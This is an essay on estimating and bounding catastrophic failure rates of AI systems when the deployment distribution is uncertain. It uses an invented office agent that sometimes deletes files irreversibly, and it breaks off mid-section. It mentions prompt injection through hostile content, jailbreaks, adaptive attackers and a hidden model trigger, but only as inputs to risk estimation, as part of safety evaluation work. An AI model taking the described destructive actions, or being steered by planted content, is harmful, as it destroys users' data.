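# Estimating and reporting catastrophic failure rates of AI systems when the deployment distribution is uncertain

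## What a failure rate depends on

The failure rate of a system is the proportion of its uses that end in some specified bad outcome. Engineers state such rates for aircraft computers, reactor protection systems and telephone switches. For AI systems, the need for such estimates is most pressing for catastrophic failures, which do so much harm that their rate should be estimated before any occur. An AI system's failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs it receives, which an evaluator knows only in part before release. That distribution depends partly on what users will do with the product next year and partly on people who will try to make the system fail.

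An evaluator who is unsure of the deployment distribution can report the lowest and highest failure rates over a set of possible distributions, the highest rate among distributions close to the one already tested, or an average rate over described scenarios of use. All three start from the same definition of a failure rate and the same sampling arithmetic.

### The definition

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, treat the inputs to a running program as random, with some more frequent than others. Their name for the inputs together with their relative frequencies is the operational profile. The equivalent term for AI systems is the deployment distribution: how often each kind of input will occur in actual use. Write P(x) for the frequency of input x and q(x) for the chance that the system fails on it. Then, summing over all inputs,

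failure rate = Σ P(x) · q(x)

The elicitation probability of an input x, written q(x), is the chance that a single run of the system on x produces the bad behaviour. For a conventional program that starts each run from the same state, q(x) is either 0 or 1. A language model's output is usually partly random, so its q(x) can also lie anywhere in between.

Nobody can list every input, so evaluators group them. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2021) divides the input space into small cells, multiplies the share of deployment inputs in each cell by the cell's failure rate, and adds the results to get the overall failure rate. The same calculation works with a few broad classes if the inputs tested in each class resemble those the system will receive from that class in deployment.

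That proviso is easy to violate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small language models on school maths problems, with about 100,000 variants of each problem template, and found that failures cluster. On a template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For a user whose problems never contain that value, the model is much more reliable than the tester's average suggests.

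The definition must also specify what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), with 9,000 outputs per model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases, substantially more often than GPT-OSS. How the two models compare therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. Reliability engineers normally count failures of every severity, so a system can be reliable in that sense but still unsafe if its rare failures do terrible harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) that this distinction between reliability and safety doesn't affect the statistics when every failure under study is catastrophic.

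### The office agent

An invented example illustrates the arithmetic. An AI agent, called the office agent, handles documents, messages and files for office workers. A failure is an irreversible destructive action, such as deleting the only copy of a folder. A trial is one complete task, begun from a fresh state. The evaluator sorts tasks into three classes: routine tasks, tasks with tools the agent has not encountered before, and tasks in which the agent reads hostile content, meaning text planted to misdirect it.

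| Class of task | Share of past use | Trials | Failures | Observed rate | Contribution per 100,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 97% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar tools | 2.9% | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.58 |
| Hostile content | 0.1% | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.50 |

The contributions add up to 1.08 failures per 100,000 tasks. This is the nominal rate because it uses the nominal distribution, which is the single distribution an evaluator starts from. Here, that distribution is the mix of past traffic.

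If the agent stays the same but hostile content grows from 0.1% to 1% of tasks, replacing routine work, the rate rises to 5.58 per 100,000.

Pooling the tests would also have given a wrong answer. The evaluator saw 52 failures in 1,020,000 trials, or 5.1 per 100,000, but that rate depends on the evaluator's decision to use hostile content in about 1% of the trials. Zhao and colleagues note that developers tend to collect balanced data so that a system does well on every category, and the proportions in a balanced set need not match those in actual use.

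Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, concludes that reliability should be assessed for specified users and conditions of use. Two people can run the same version of a model and meet failures at different rates because one of them sends more of the inputs that trigger a fault. Zhao cites an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. On those scores, a user who sends nine easier tasks for every harder one would see errors in about 13% of tasks, and a user with the reverse mix would see them in about 41%.

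Zhao wants claims to include the users, the unit of use, the failure, the version of the service and the statistical confidence. In one example, a customer-support model qualifies for release only if the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of serious failures per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. A model with an estimated rate of 1.8% and an upper limit of 2.9% does not qualify.

The core of this seems right, and it follows from the definition. The wider programme is less certain, since Zhao presents it as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated as a whole. The individual user may also be the wrong unit for catastrophic failures. If the office agent wipes a shared archive, colleagues who never used the agent lose their files too, and a developer deciding whether to release it is responsible for failures across all users. The relevant P(x) is then the distribution of inputs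 across the whole population, weighted by how much each person uses the agent. This distribution is no easier to know in advance than a single user's.

### Three gaps between test and deployment

The simplest difference between testing and deployment is scale. A deployed system handles far more queries than anyone tested, and the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate. At its nominal rate, the office agent would cause about 108 irreversible losses in ten million tasks. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with more than a billion users running agents continuously, even a failure probability of one in a billion can produce many failures. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour.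 At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over its 30-year life. Scale by itself changes neither P(x) nor q(x), but it makes smaller failure rates matter, including rates that testing could not detect.

Drift changes P(x), for example when users find new purposes for a product, an employer connects new tools, or a different group of customers signs up. (If the developer updates the model, q(x) changes and the old tests become partly obsolete. The model then needs testing again, but this is not a problem about distributions.) Drift can be unintentional, and past traffic gives some guide to it. For instance, an evaluator can check how much the share of traffic involving unfamiliar tools changed last year.

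Past frequencies are much less useful when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a certain document always makes the office agent delete files, but no such document appeared in last year's traffic. It adds nothing to the nominal rate, yet an attacker who finds it can send it as often as they like and look for a replacement when the developer blocks it. Zhao therefore excludes adaptive attackers from the reliability claim, because their choices need not follow the operational sampling model, and asks for separate adversarial evaluation. The office agent's 0.5% is also only the failure rate on the hostile documents the evaluator happened to assemble, and a more skilful attacker would use different ones.

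*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise distinguishes incidental distribution shifts from those that people cause deliberately with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Either kind can make catastrophic failures significantly more common.

### Chance and ambiguity

Even if the evaluator knows for certain that 0.1% of future tasks will contain hostile content, they don't know whether the next task will. This uncertainty is due to chance, and it mostly averages out over many tasks. If the nominal rate is exactly right and tasks are independent, ten million tasks will produce about 108 failures, give or take 20.

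Now suppose the evaluator does not know whether the hostile share will be 0.1% or 1%. The expected count is then either about 108 or about 558, and the "give or take 20" does not help determine which. This uncertainty about which probability distribution applies is called ambiguity. It does not average out over more tasks, because they all come from the same unknown mix.

Zhao describes a related distinction for ordinary software. A fault in a fixed program causes a failure every time the program receives an input that triggers it, so the fault itself is not random. The assessor is uncertain partly about which inputs trigger failures and partly about which inputs the program will receive in use. More test results help with the first but, as Zhao says, do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative input profile.

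One response is to stop pretending to know the distribution and write down all the ones that remain possible. The result is an ambiguity set, which the literature on imprecise probability knows as a credal set. Software testers were doing this well before language models. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, start from the observation that a tester usually cannot know, before release, how often customers will use each module of a program. Records from similar software give a rough estimate. They then define the set in either of two ways:

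- as intervals, with a floor and a ceiling on the share of each module and all shares adding to one;
- as an ellipsoid, containing every profile within a stated distance of a nominal one, where a smaller distance expresses more trust in the nominal profile.

Their tester chooses which modules to test in order to do well under the least favourable profile in the set. For the office agent, an interval set would give each of the three shares a minimum and a maximum, which leads to bounds on the failure rate instead of a single figure. These limits are hard to justify. If the set leaves out next year's actual mix, next year's failure rate can exceed the upper bound, and the calculation will not reveal that the mix was left out.

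### Tests that find faults and tests that estimate rates

Much of what AI developers know about failures comes from people looking for them, and this evidence does not convert directly into a failure rate. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which probes software for defects so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which runs the software on inputs that occur as often as they would in real use and waits for failures to appear. A debug tester deliberately picks cases that seem likely to fail. This may well be the better way to find defects, but the proportion of those cases that fail depends on how well the tester picks them.

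Edward Adams analysed the design errors that customers reported in IBM software from 1975 to 1980. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about one third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, instead describes the third as a share of reports, and gives the interval as more than 60,000 operational months (5,000 years). Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these "5,000-year bugs" lowers the failure rate by 0.02 per year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2. The number of known or repaired defects is therefore weak evidence of how high or low the failure rate is.

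Somebody noticed a 5,000-year bug within six years, presumably because so many machines were running the software. With 5,000 copies running, such a bug causes a failure about once a year somewhere. With a million copies it causes 200 failures a year, and if each one destroys something irreplaceable, the bug was well worth finding. Frankl and colleagues explicitly rank bugs only by how often they cause failures and set the consequences aside. An evaluator of catastrophic risk has to take the consequences into account. The simplest way is to count only catastrophic failures in the rate, as the office agent example does, and then multiply by the scale of use.

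The two kinds of testing can also share data. A tester can sample failure-prone inputs far more often than they occur, then scale down each result by how much its input was over-sampled. Kim and colleagues did this on their maths problems and, in the best case, needed 156 times fewer model runs than plain sampling for the same precision. But the correction depends on P(x), which was uniform by construction in their experiment and is uncertain for an unreleased product.

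### What a sample can show

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials from the right distribution and sees no failure. If the true rate is p, the probability of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper limit. A system with a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in 95% or more of such test campaigns. The office agent's million routine trials without a failure therefore give an upper limit of 3 in a million, or 0.0003%, but don't show that the rate is zero.

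The Clopper-Pearson limit extends the same reasoning to samples that contain failures. For k failures in n trials, it is the value of p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures falls to 5%. For the 2 failures with unfamiliar tools, the limit is about 6.3/n, or 0.063%, roughly three times the observed rate. For the 50 failures on hostile content, it is about 63/n, or 0.63%, only a quarter above the observed rate.

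The rule implies that putting an upper limit of one in 100,000 on a failure rate takes 300,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a billion takes three billion. Measuring a rate takes more trials than bounding it. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* treats all rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as too low to measure by naive sampling.

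A Bayesian analysis also needs long tests to support a low failure rate, unless it starts with confidence in the program. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who begins with no view about a program, and watches it run for some number of hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, that observer must first see a billion hours without failure. Anyone who claims more after a short test is relying on prior confidence and needs to explain its basis.

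All of this assumes that trials are independent. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents from their model because memory and tool use make each outcome depend on earlier ones. Counting each whole task, started from a fresh state, as one trial, as the office agent's evaluator does, removes part of the dependence. But if 10,000 trials were built from 50 hostile documents, the effective number of independent trials would still be much closer to 50 than the formula assumes.

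With those reservations, the evaluator can put the three upper limits into the original sum:

0.97 × 0.0003% + 0.029 × 0.063% + 0.001 × 0.63% ≈ 0.00275%

That is 2.75 failures per 100,000 tasks, against the nominal 1.08. (It is not quite a 95% limit itself. Three independent 95% limits all hold together with a probability of at least 0.95³, about 86%, and that is the guarantee the sum inherits.)

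Of the 2.75, unfamiliar tools account for 1.83, hostile content for 0.63 and routine work for 0.29. Another million clean routine trials would therefore lower the total by only about 0.15, while another 90,000 trials with unfamiliar tools would lower it by about 1.0 if failures kept occurring at the same rate. Neither set of trials would provide any information about next year's mix. If hostile content makes up 1% of that mix, the same three limits give a total of 8.4 per 100,000.

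## Lower and upper failure rates from sets of distributions

An evaluator with an ambiguity set of possible task mixes can calculate the failure rate under each one and report the lowest and the highest. The theory behind this approach is called imprecise probability. Philosophers treat it mainly as a model of belief, but the mathematics applies equally well to a set of deployment distributions.

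### Lower and upper probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the description gives no reason to favour any value in that range.

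Imprecise probability represents this situation with a set of probability distributions, one for each possible composition of the urn. The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that A has under any distribution in the set, and the upper probability is the largest. Blue therefore has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, while both are 1/3 for red. The two quantities obey a simple rule:

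upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A

A single probability can't express the difference between red and blue. Someone who must give one number for blue will probably say 1/3, by symmetry with yellow. That is the same number they would give for red, even though only red's chance is known.

The same definitions work for averages. The failure rate Σ P(x) · q(x) is the expected value of q under the deployment distribution P. The lower and upper failure rates are the smallest and largest values of this sum as P ranges over the ambiguity set. If the set is defined by a minimum and maximum share for each class of task, these values are easy to find because the failure rate is linear in the shares. They occur at corners of the set, where as many shares as possible are at their minimum or maximum.

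### The office agent's interval

Suppose the evaluator considers how customers and attackers might behave next year and can only say that unfamiliar tools will feature in 1% to 20% of tasks and hostile content in 0.01% to 5%. The remaining 75% to 98.99% are routine tasks, which add nothing to the failure rate because the agent never failed on one.

| Class of task | Range of shares | Observed failures per 100,000 tasks of this class | Contribution at lowest share | Contribution at highest share |
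| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar tools | 1% to 20% | 20 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Hostile content | 0.01% to 5% | 500 | 0.05 | 25 |
| Total per 100,000 tasks | | | 0.25 | 29 |

The failure rate therefore ranges from 0.25 to 29 per 100,000 tasks, or from 25 to 2,900 irreversible losses over ten million tasks.

The upper rate is about 27 times the nominal rate of 1.08. Sampling error matters much less: putting the 95% upper limit for each class into the nominal mix raised the rate to 2.75, which is about 2.5 times the nominal figure. If the evaluator ran unlimited further trials and they confirmed the observed rates, the sampling error would vanish and the interval would still run from 0.25 to 29. (Using the three upper limits and the worst mix together gives about 44.)

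Information about the mix would help more, because hostile content accounts for nearly all of the interval's width. If the evaluator had good reason to believe that hostile content would never appear in more than 1% of tasks, the upper rate would fall from 29 to 9.

### Reading the interval

The failure rate is certain to lie in the range from 0.25 to 29 if next year's mix lies in the set and the class rates are right, but it could fall outside the range if the mix lies outside the set. This differs from a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. No such percentage applies to this range.

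No point inside the interval is a best estimate, including the midpoint, 14.6. If the evaluator treats all values as equally likely, the resulting estimate depends on how the unknown quantity is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an argument of this kind by the philosopher Jake Chandler, which can be applied to the office agent. If every hostile share between 0.01% and 5% is equally likely, the average share is 2.5%, and hostile content contributes 12.5 failures per 100,000 tasks. But the evaluator could also describe the same range as one hostile task in every N, with N between 20 and 10,000. If every value of N is equally likely, the average share is only 0.06%, and hostile content contributes 0.3 failures per 100,000 tasks. The two contributions differ by a factor of 40, although neither calculation is meant to favor any value.

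The two endpoints also leave out much of what the set contains. Suppose the developer halves the agent's failure rate on hostile content and changes nothing else. The new interval is 0.23 to 16.5, which overlaps almost entirely with the old one. Someone who saw only the intervals might conclude that the evidence does not show which version is safer. In fact the new version has a lower failure rate under every mix in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a range of values for each proposition is not an adequate summary of a set of distributions, because relations between the propositions disappear. An evaluator comparing two systems should therefore compare them mix by mix. (Deciding whether to release a system when the intervals leave the matter open takes a further rule, on which there are several proposals.)

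### Sets of priors and the imprecise beta model

The interval above uses the observed failure rate in each class as if it were exact. A set of distributions can also represent uncertainty about the true rates, and this uncertainty does shrink with more testing.

A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior distribution for the unknown failure rate of a class and updates it on the test results. If trials are independent, the convenient choice is a beta distribution, which has two parameters. Write them as s·t and s·(1 − t). Then t is the average failure rate under the prior, and s is the weight of the prior, measured in trials. After k failures in n trials, Bayes' rule adds k to the first parameter and n − k to the second. The mean of the resulting posterior distribution is

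(k + s·t) / (n + s)

An analyst with no information about the system has no basis for choosing t. The imprecise beta model therefore fixes s and keeps every t between 0 and 1. The posterior mean then lies between

k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s)

This is equivalent to adding s imaginary trials to the data and counting them all as successes for the lower bound and as failures for the upper bound. The gap between the bounds is s / (n + s), which is 1 before any real trials and 1/2 after s of them, and approaches zero as n grows.

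Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), extended this model to any number of categories and called it the imprecise Dirichlet model. His standard example is a bag of marbles whose contents are unknown. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, works through a case where six draws produce three blue marbles, two green and one red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8. A single uniform prior gives 1/4 if the analyst lists the possible colours as "red" and "other", but 1/5 if they list four colours. Walley's interval is the same however the analyst divides up the marbles that aren't red. The bounds on the probability that the office agent takes a destructive action therefore do not depend on how many kinds of harmless outcome the evaluator distinguishes.

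The choice of s is a compromise. As s approaches zero, the bounds converge on the observed frequency, so one draw of a red marble would make the analyst sure that every marble is red. As s grows without limit, no amount of data narrows the interval. Bernard suggests 1 or 2. At s = 1, the model's bounds are already wide enough to contain the results of the usual one-sided frequentist tests and of several Bayesian priors meant to express ignorance.

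For the routine class, with no failures in a million trials, s = 2 gives a posterior mean between 0 and 2/1,000,002, or about 0.0002%. The 0.0003% from the earlier rule of 3/n is a 95% limit, so it should be compared with the 95th percentile of the posterior under the least favourable prior, not with this bound on the mean. That percentile is exactly the Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.0003% when s = 1, and about 0.00047% when s = 2.

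The bounds for the other two classes are 0.02% to 0.04% for unfamiliar tools and 0.50% to 0.52% for hostile content. The overall rate then lies between 1.08 and 1.87 per 100,000 with the nominal mix, and between 0.25 and 34 per 100,000 with the full set of mixes.

Applying the same model to traffic logs would not give a reliable interval for the future mix. As Bernard sets it out, the model assumes that past and future observations are random draws from one population with a fixed composition, and drift and attackers both violate this assumption. With ten million logged tasks and s = 2, the bounds on each share would be only 0.00002 percentage points apart, but such an interval from last year's logs is very weak evidence about next year's hostile share. The range of 0.01% to 5% has to come from judgement about how use might change.

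### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combined sets of priors with explicit weights in HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability), a method for language models. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a stated operational profile. Reliability equals one minus the failure rate when n = 1 and falls as n grows. By this definition, the office agent has a 78% chance of completing 100,000 tasks without an irreversible loss if its failure rate is at the lower bound, and practically no chance if it is at the upper bound.

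HIP-LLM has three levels. The bottom level consists of subdomains, such as basic Python problems. Each subdomain has an unknown success rate with a beta prior, and the evaluator counts the successes in a number of trials. The middle level consists of domains, such as coding. Subdomains in the same domain share a prior mean and a prior strength, both unknown, so results in one subdomain affect the estimates for the others. The estimate for a subdomain with few trials moves towards the domain's average, while the estimate for one with many trials depends mostly on its own data. The top level is the LLM as a whole, and HIP-LLM treats the domains below it as independent.

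The priors for a domain's mean and strength have four parameters in total, and the analyst gives a range for each instead of a single value. The program tries many combinations of values from these ranges and computes a posterior distribution for each combination. It then combines the success rates at each level of the hierarchy to get those at the level above, weighting each kind of task by how often it occurs in use. The output at each level is an envelope formed by the lowest and highest cumulative probability curves. The envelope gives, for example, the lower and upper probability that a model's success rate exceeds 80%.

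Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried this on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using two coding and two reading-comprehension benchmarks. They had no data on real use, so they weighted the benchmarks by size, which put 85% of the weight on reading. They warn against using such weights for a real deployment.

The models' accuracy was between 42% and 50% on coding and between 88% and 91% on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about short passages. On RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams, three of the models scored between 82% and 86%, and the fourth, GPT-4o, scored 55.2%. Zhao's example uses this score and GPT-4o's 90.9% on BoolQ.

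GPT-4o's envelopes were clearly separate when the researchers set RACE-H's share of the reading tasks to 10%, 51.7% and 90%. Its weighted average accuracies at those shares are about 87%, 72% and 59%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so its averages are 89%, 87% and 85%, and its envelopes largely overlapped. Moving weight from one class to another changes the overall failure rate by the amount moved times the difference between the two classes' failure rates. Uncertainty about the mix therefore doesn't matter for a system that fails equally often on every class, but it is the main source of uncertainty about the failure rate of the office agent, which never failed on routine tasks and failed on one in 200 tasks with hostile content.

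However, HIP-LLM's envelopes cover only sampling error and the choice of prior, not uncertainty about the usage mix. The usage weights are either constants or random variables with their own probability distribution, and each of the three mixes was a separate run. An evaluator who wants lower and upper success rates over a set of mixes has to compute them as an extra step. For GPT-4o on the reading tasks, they would be roughly 59% and 87%.

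In a simulation where HIP-LLM had the correct weights, the choice of prior moved its estimate of the overall success rate by less than one percentage point, while sampling error moved it by several. The true rate was 58.6%, and each subdomain had 100 to 1,000 trials. HIP-LLM's median estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, and its widest 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%. Three methods with a single prior gave medians between 57.5% and 58.0%, with only slightly narrower intervals. The results for larger samples are harder to use because two of the three ranges of medians reported for HIP-LLM lie outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible.

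Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues rank GPT-4o second overall, but when their reported accuracies are averaged using their own weights, GPT-4o scores about 68% and the other three models score 80% to 81%. The effect of reweighting does not depend on this ranking because it follows from the accuracies alone.

The method assumes that tasks are independent, which rules out applying it to agents. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the effect of memory by asking 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous conversation. They then recomputed the envelopes with a BoolQ success rate of 94.0% or 94.5% instead of 91.5%, and the envelopes shifted smoothly. But this appears to test only a change in the success rate, and correlated outcomes would also make a given number of trials less informative. As a next step, they suggest models with hidden states that change over a conversation.

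All the failure rates in their experiments on real models were also above 5%, far higher than one in 100,000. At low rates, evaluators need to be careful about sharing information between subdomains. If an evaluator put routine tasks and hostile content in one domain and had only a handful of hostile trials, a million routine trials without a failure would pull down the estimate for hostile content.

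### Sets too wide to learn from

A common objection to imprecise probability is that a set that honestly reflects the evaluator's uncertainty is often too wide to be useful. If the evaluator rules out no mix, the office agent's failure rate can be anywhere from 0 per 100,000, the rate for its safest class, to 500 per 100,000, the rate for its most dangerous one.

Sometimes evidence cannot narrow the interval, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose an evaluator says only that the probability of a hidden trigger in a model lies between 0 and 1. The prior odds then range from zero to infinity. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a factor that expresses the strength of the evidence, and multiplying by any positive, finite factor leaves the range unchanged.

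Walley accepted the result. In his 1991 book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls such priors "rather trivial models" of complete ignorance and notes that priors close to them can still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that a completely vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) argues that belief inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

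The set of priors in the imprecise beta model avoids this problem. Before any data, its interval for the probability of failure on the next trial is also 0 to 1, but the upper bound falls to about 2 in a million after a million trials without a failure. The bound can fall because s is fixed, which limits how much data it takes to overturn any prior in the set.

This solution can fail if the observer sometimes records the wrong outcome, as Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) show in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*. In their simplest case, there are two possible outcomes, s = 2, and the observer has recorded the first outcome in both of two trials. With perfect recording, the probability that the next outcome is of the same type lies between 0.5 and 1. If each outcome has any chance, however small, of being recorded as the other, the interval goes back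 to 0 to 1. More generally, Piatti and colleagues prove that it stays there however many observations follow.

This happens because the set contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty. If a prior puts nearly all its probability on the agent always failing, the best explanation of a million recorded successes is a million grading errors. This matters for AI evaluations because the grader is often another model and sometimes makes mistakes.

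I don't think this result makes the approach useless, because the trouble comes from a tiny part of the set.

In another of their examples, with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, the estimate reaches 1 only when t is within about one hundred-thousandth of 1. If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates and excludes values of t very close to 0 and 1, the interval again narrows with more data. But the evaluator must then defend a claim about the system that they made before testing it. Conservative Bayesian inference, a related method that takes the least favourable prior consistent with a few stated beliefs, has the same drawback.

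### Intervals that widen with information

Learning something can also make an interval wider, an effect known as dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether a statement X is true. White writes X on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the heads and tails markings. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. If the coin lands with X showing, it has landed heads if and only if X is true. The probability of heads is now the probability of X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The interval widens in the same way if the negation of X lands face up.

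White considers this a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probability, because you know before the toss that your interval will be 0 to 1 whatever you see, yet it is not 0 to 1 already. One reply is that each distribution in the set is updated sensibly. Ten people with different opinions about X would all begin at 1/2 for heads and then disagree after the toss, and none of them would have made a mistake. It also matters which side lands up, even though the interval is the same, because a distribution that makes heads likely in one case makes it unlikely in the other.

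Dilation can easily occur in testing. Suppose half of the office agent's 10,000 hostile trials used emails and half used web pages, and nobody recorded which kind produced the 50 failures. The observed rate for all hostile content is 0.5%. The evaluator then learns that next year's attackers will use only emails. Anywhere from none to all of the 50 failures could have come from the 5,000 email trials, so the observed rate for emails could be anywhere from 0% to 1%. The range would be the same if the evaluator had learned that attackers would use only web pages.

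The wider interval seems right in this case, because the 0.5% figure was precise only for an even split between emails and web pages, and the new information shows that the split will not be even. The evaluator can resolve this by checking which trials failed. But dilation means that the width of an interval does not reliably indicate how much evidence supports it, and that the statistician I. J. Good's result that free information never has negative expected value no longer holds in general.

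### Where the endpoints come from

The case for imprecise probability begins with the objection that a single number is falsely precise, but the exact endpoints of a range seem open to the same objection. For example, a range for the hostile share that stops at 5% needs a reason not to stop at 4% or 10%. One could put a set of possible values around each endpoint, but those sets would need endpoints too. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that this regress should stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pragmatic reply that a model of uncertainty should be only as complicated as its purpose requires, and that some purposes require a set.

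That reply justifies using a set, but not choosing 5% over 10% as the ceiling. A ceiling of 10% would raise the office agent's upper rate from 29 to 54. Turning a belief into endpoints can also be hard. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an assessor who thinks that a model's success rate in a domain is between 0.8 and 0.9. They translate this into a range of 8 to 18 for one parameter of the prior and 2 to 4 for the other. But the prior mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, so these ranges also allow a mean of 8/(8 + 4), or 0.67, which the assessor had ruled out.

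Going back to one distribution would not avoid the difficulty. The nominal mix is also a set, with a floor and a ceiling for hostile content that are both 0.1%, and these are harder to defend than 0.01% and 5%. A more useful response is to publish the calculation with the interval. If u and h are the percentages of tasks with unfamiliar tools and hostile content, the office agent's failure rate per 100,000 tasks is

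0.2·u + 5·h

A reader who accepts the 20% ceiling for unfamiliar tools but thinks hostile content will stay below 2% can work out an upper rate of 14.

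## Worst-case failure rates near the tested distribution

An evaluator can build the ambiguity set around the nominal distribution instead of choosing a floor and a ceiling for each class of task. They choose a measure of distance between distributions and a radius, then report the highest failure rate over all distributions within that radius, called the distributionally robust bound. The ellipsoids that Cao and colleagues used for software modules are sets of this kind.

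Most research on such sets is about training. In distributionally robust optimisation, a developer trains a model to minimise its worst-case loss over the set. For example, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a training method that reweights each batch of examples to match the least favourable distribution within a chosen radius. An evaluator only has to calculate the worst-case failure rate of a fixed model, which is much easier, particularly when the only outcomes are failure and no failure.

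### Formulas for four distances

Suppose that each input either always causes a failure or never does. Let p be the total frequency of failing inputs under the nominal distribution P, and let w be their total frequency under another distribution Q. The worst-case failure rate is the largest w over all Q within the given radius of P.

The simplest restriction is on how much more common any single input can become. If no input is more than G times as frequent under Q as under P, then the failing inputs together are at most G times as frequent, so the worst case is

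w = G · p

The worst-case failure rate is G · p, or 1 if G · p is greater than 1. The rate reaches G · p when every failing input is G times as frequent under Q as in the tested distribution and the other inputs are rarer to compensate.

Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. Since failure is an event, a radius of d gives

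w = p + d

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) includes a short proof of a more general version, which also covers inputs that cause failures only some of the time. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses the same inequality to bound a language model's error rate when the mix of problems changes. Adding one percentage point for a possible shift is a modest correction to an error rate of 5%, but for a failure rate of one in 100,000 it would be almost the entire bound.

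The chi-square distance uses the likelihood ratio L(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which has an average of 1 under P. The distance is the variance of this ratio, Σ P(x) · (L(x) − 1)². The increase in the failure rate, w − p, is the covariance between L and an indicator that equals 1 for failing inputs and 0 for all others. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are at most √r for L, if r is the radius, and √(p(1 − p)) for the indicator. The worst case is therefore

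w = p + √(r · p(1 − p))

The fourth distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln L(x) under Q. Grouping inputs together never increases it, so the evaluator can treat all failing inputs as one outcome and all other inputs as a second. With a radius of e, the worst case is the value of w above p that solves

w · ln(w/p) + (1 − w) · ln((1 − w)/(1 − p)) = e

There is no closed formula for w, but a computer finds it immediately. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) explain in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* that you get the worst distribution by multiplying the frequency of each input by an exponential function of its loss and then rescaling. When the loss records only whether the system failed, the frequency of every failing input is multiplied by the same factor.

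### The office agent's worst cases

The office agent's nominal rate is 1.08 failures per 100,000 tasks. The table shows the worst-case failure rate, at one radius of each distance, for this agent and for an agent with a tenth of that nominal rate (0.108).

| Distance and radius | Worst-case rate | Failures per 100,000 tasks | Same, for an agent ten times safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood ratio, G = 10 | 0.011% | 10.8 | 1.08 |
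| Chi-square, r = 0.1 | 0.1% | 105 | 33 |
| Total variation, d = 0.01 | 1.0% | 1,001 | 1,000 |
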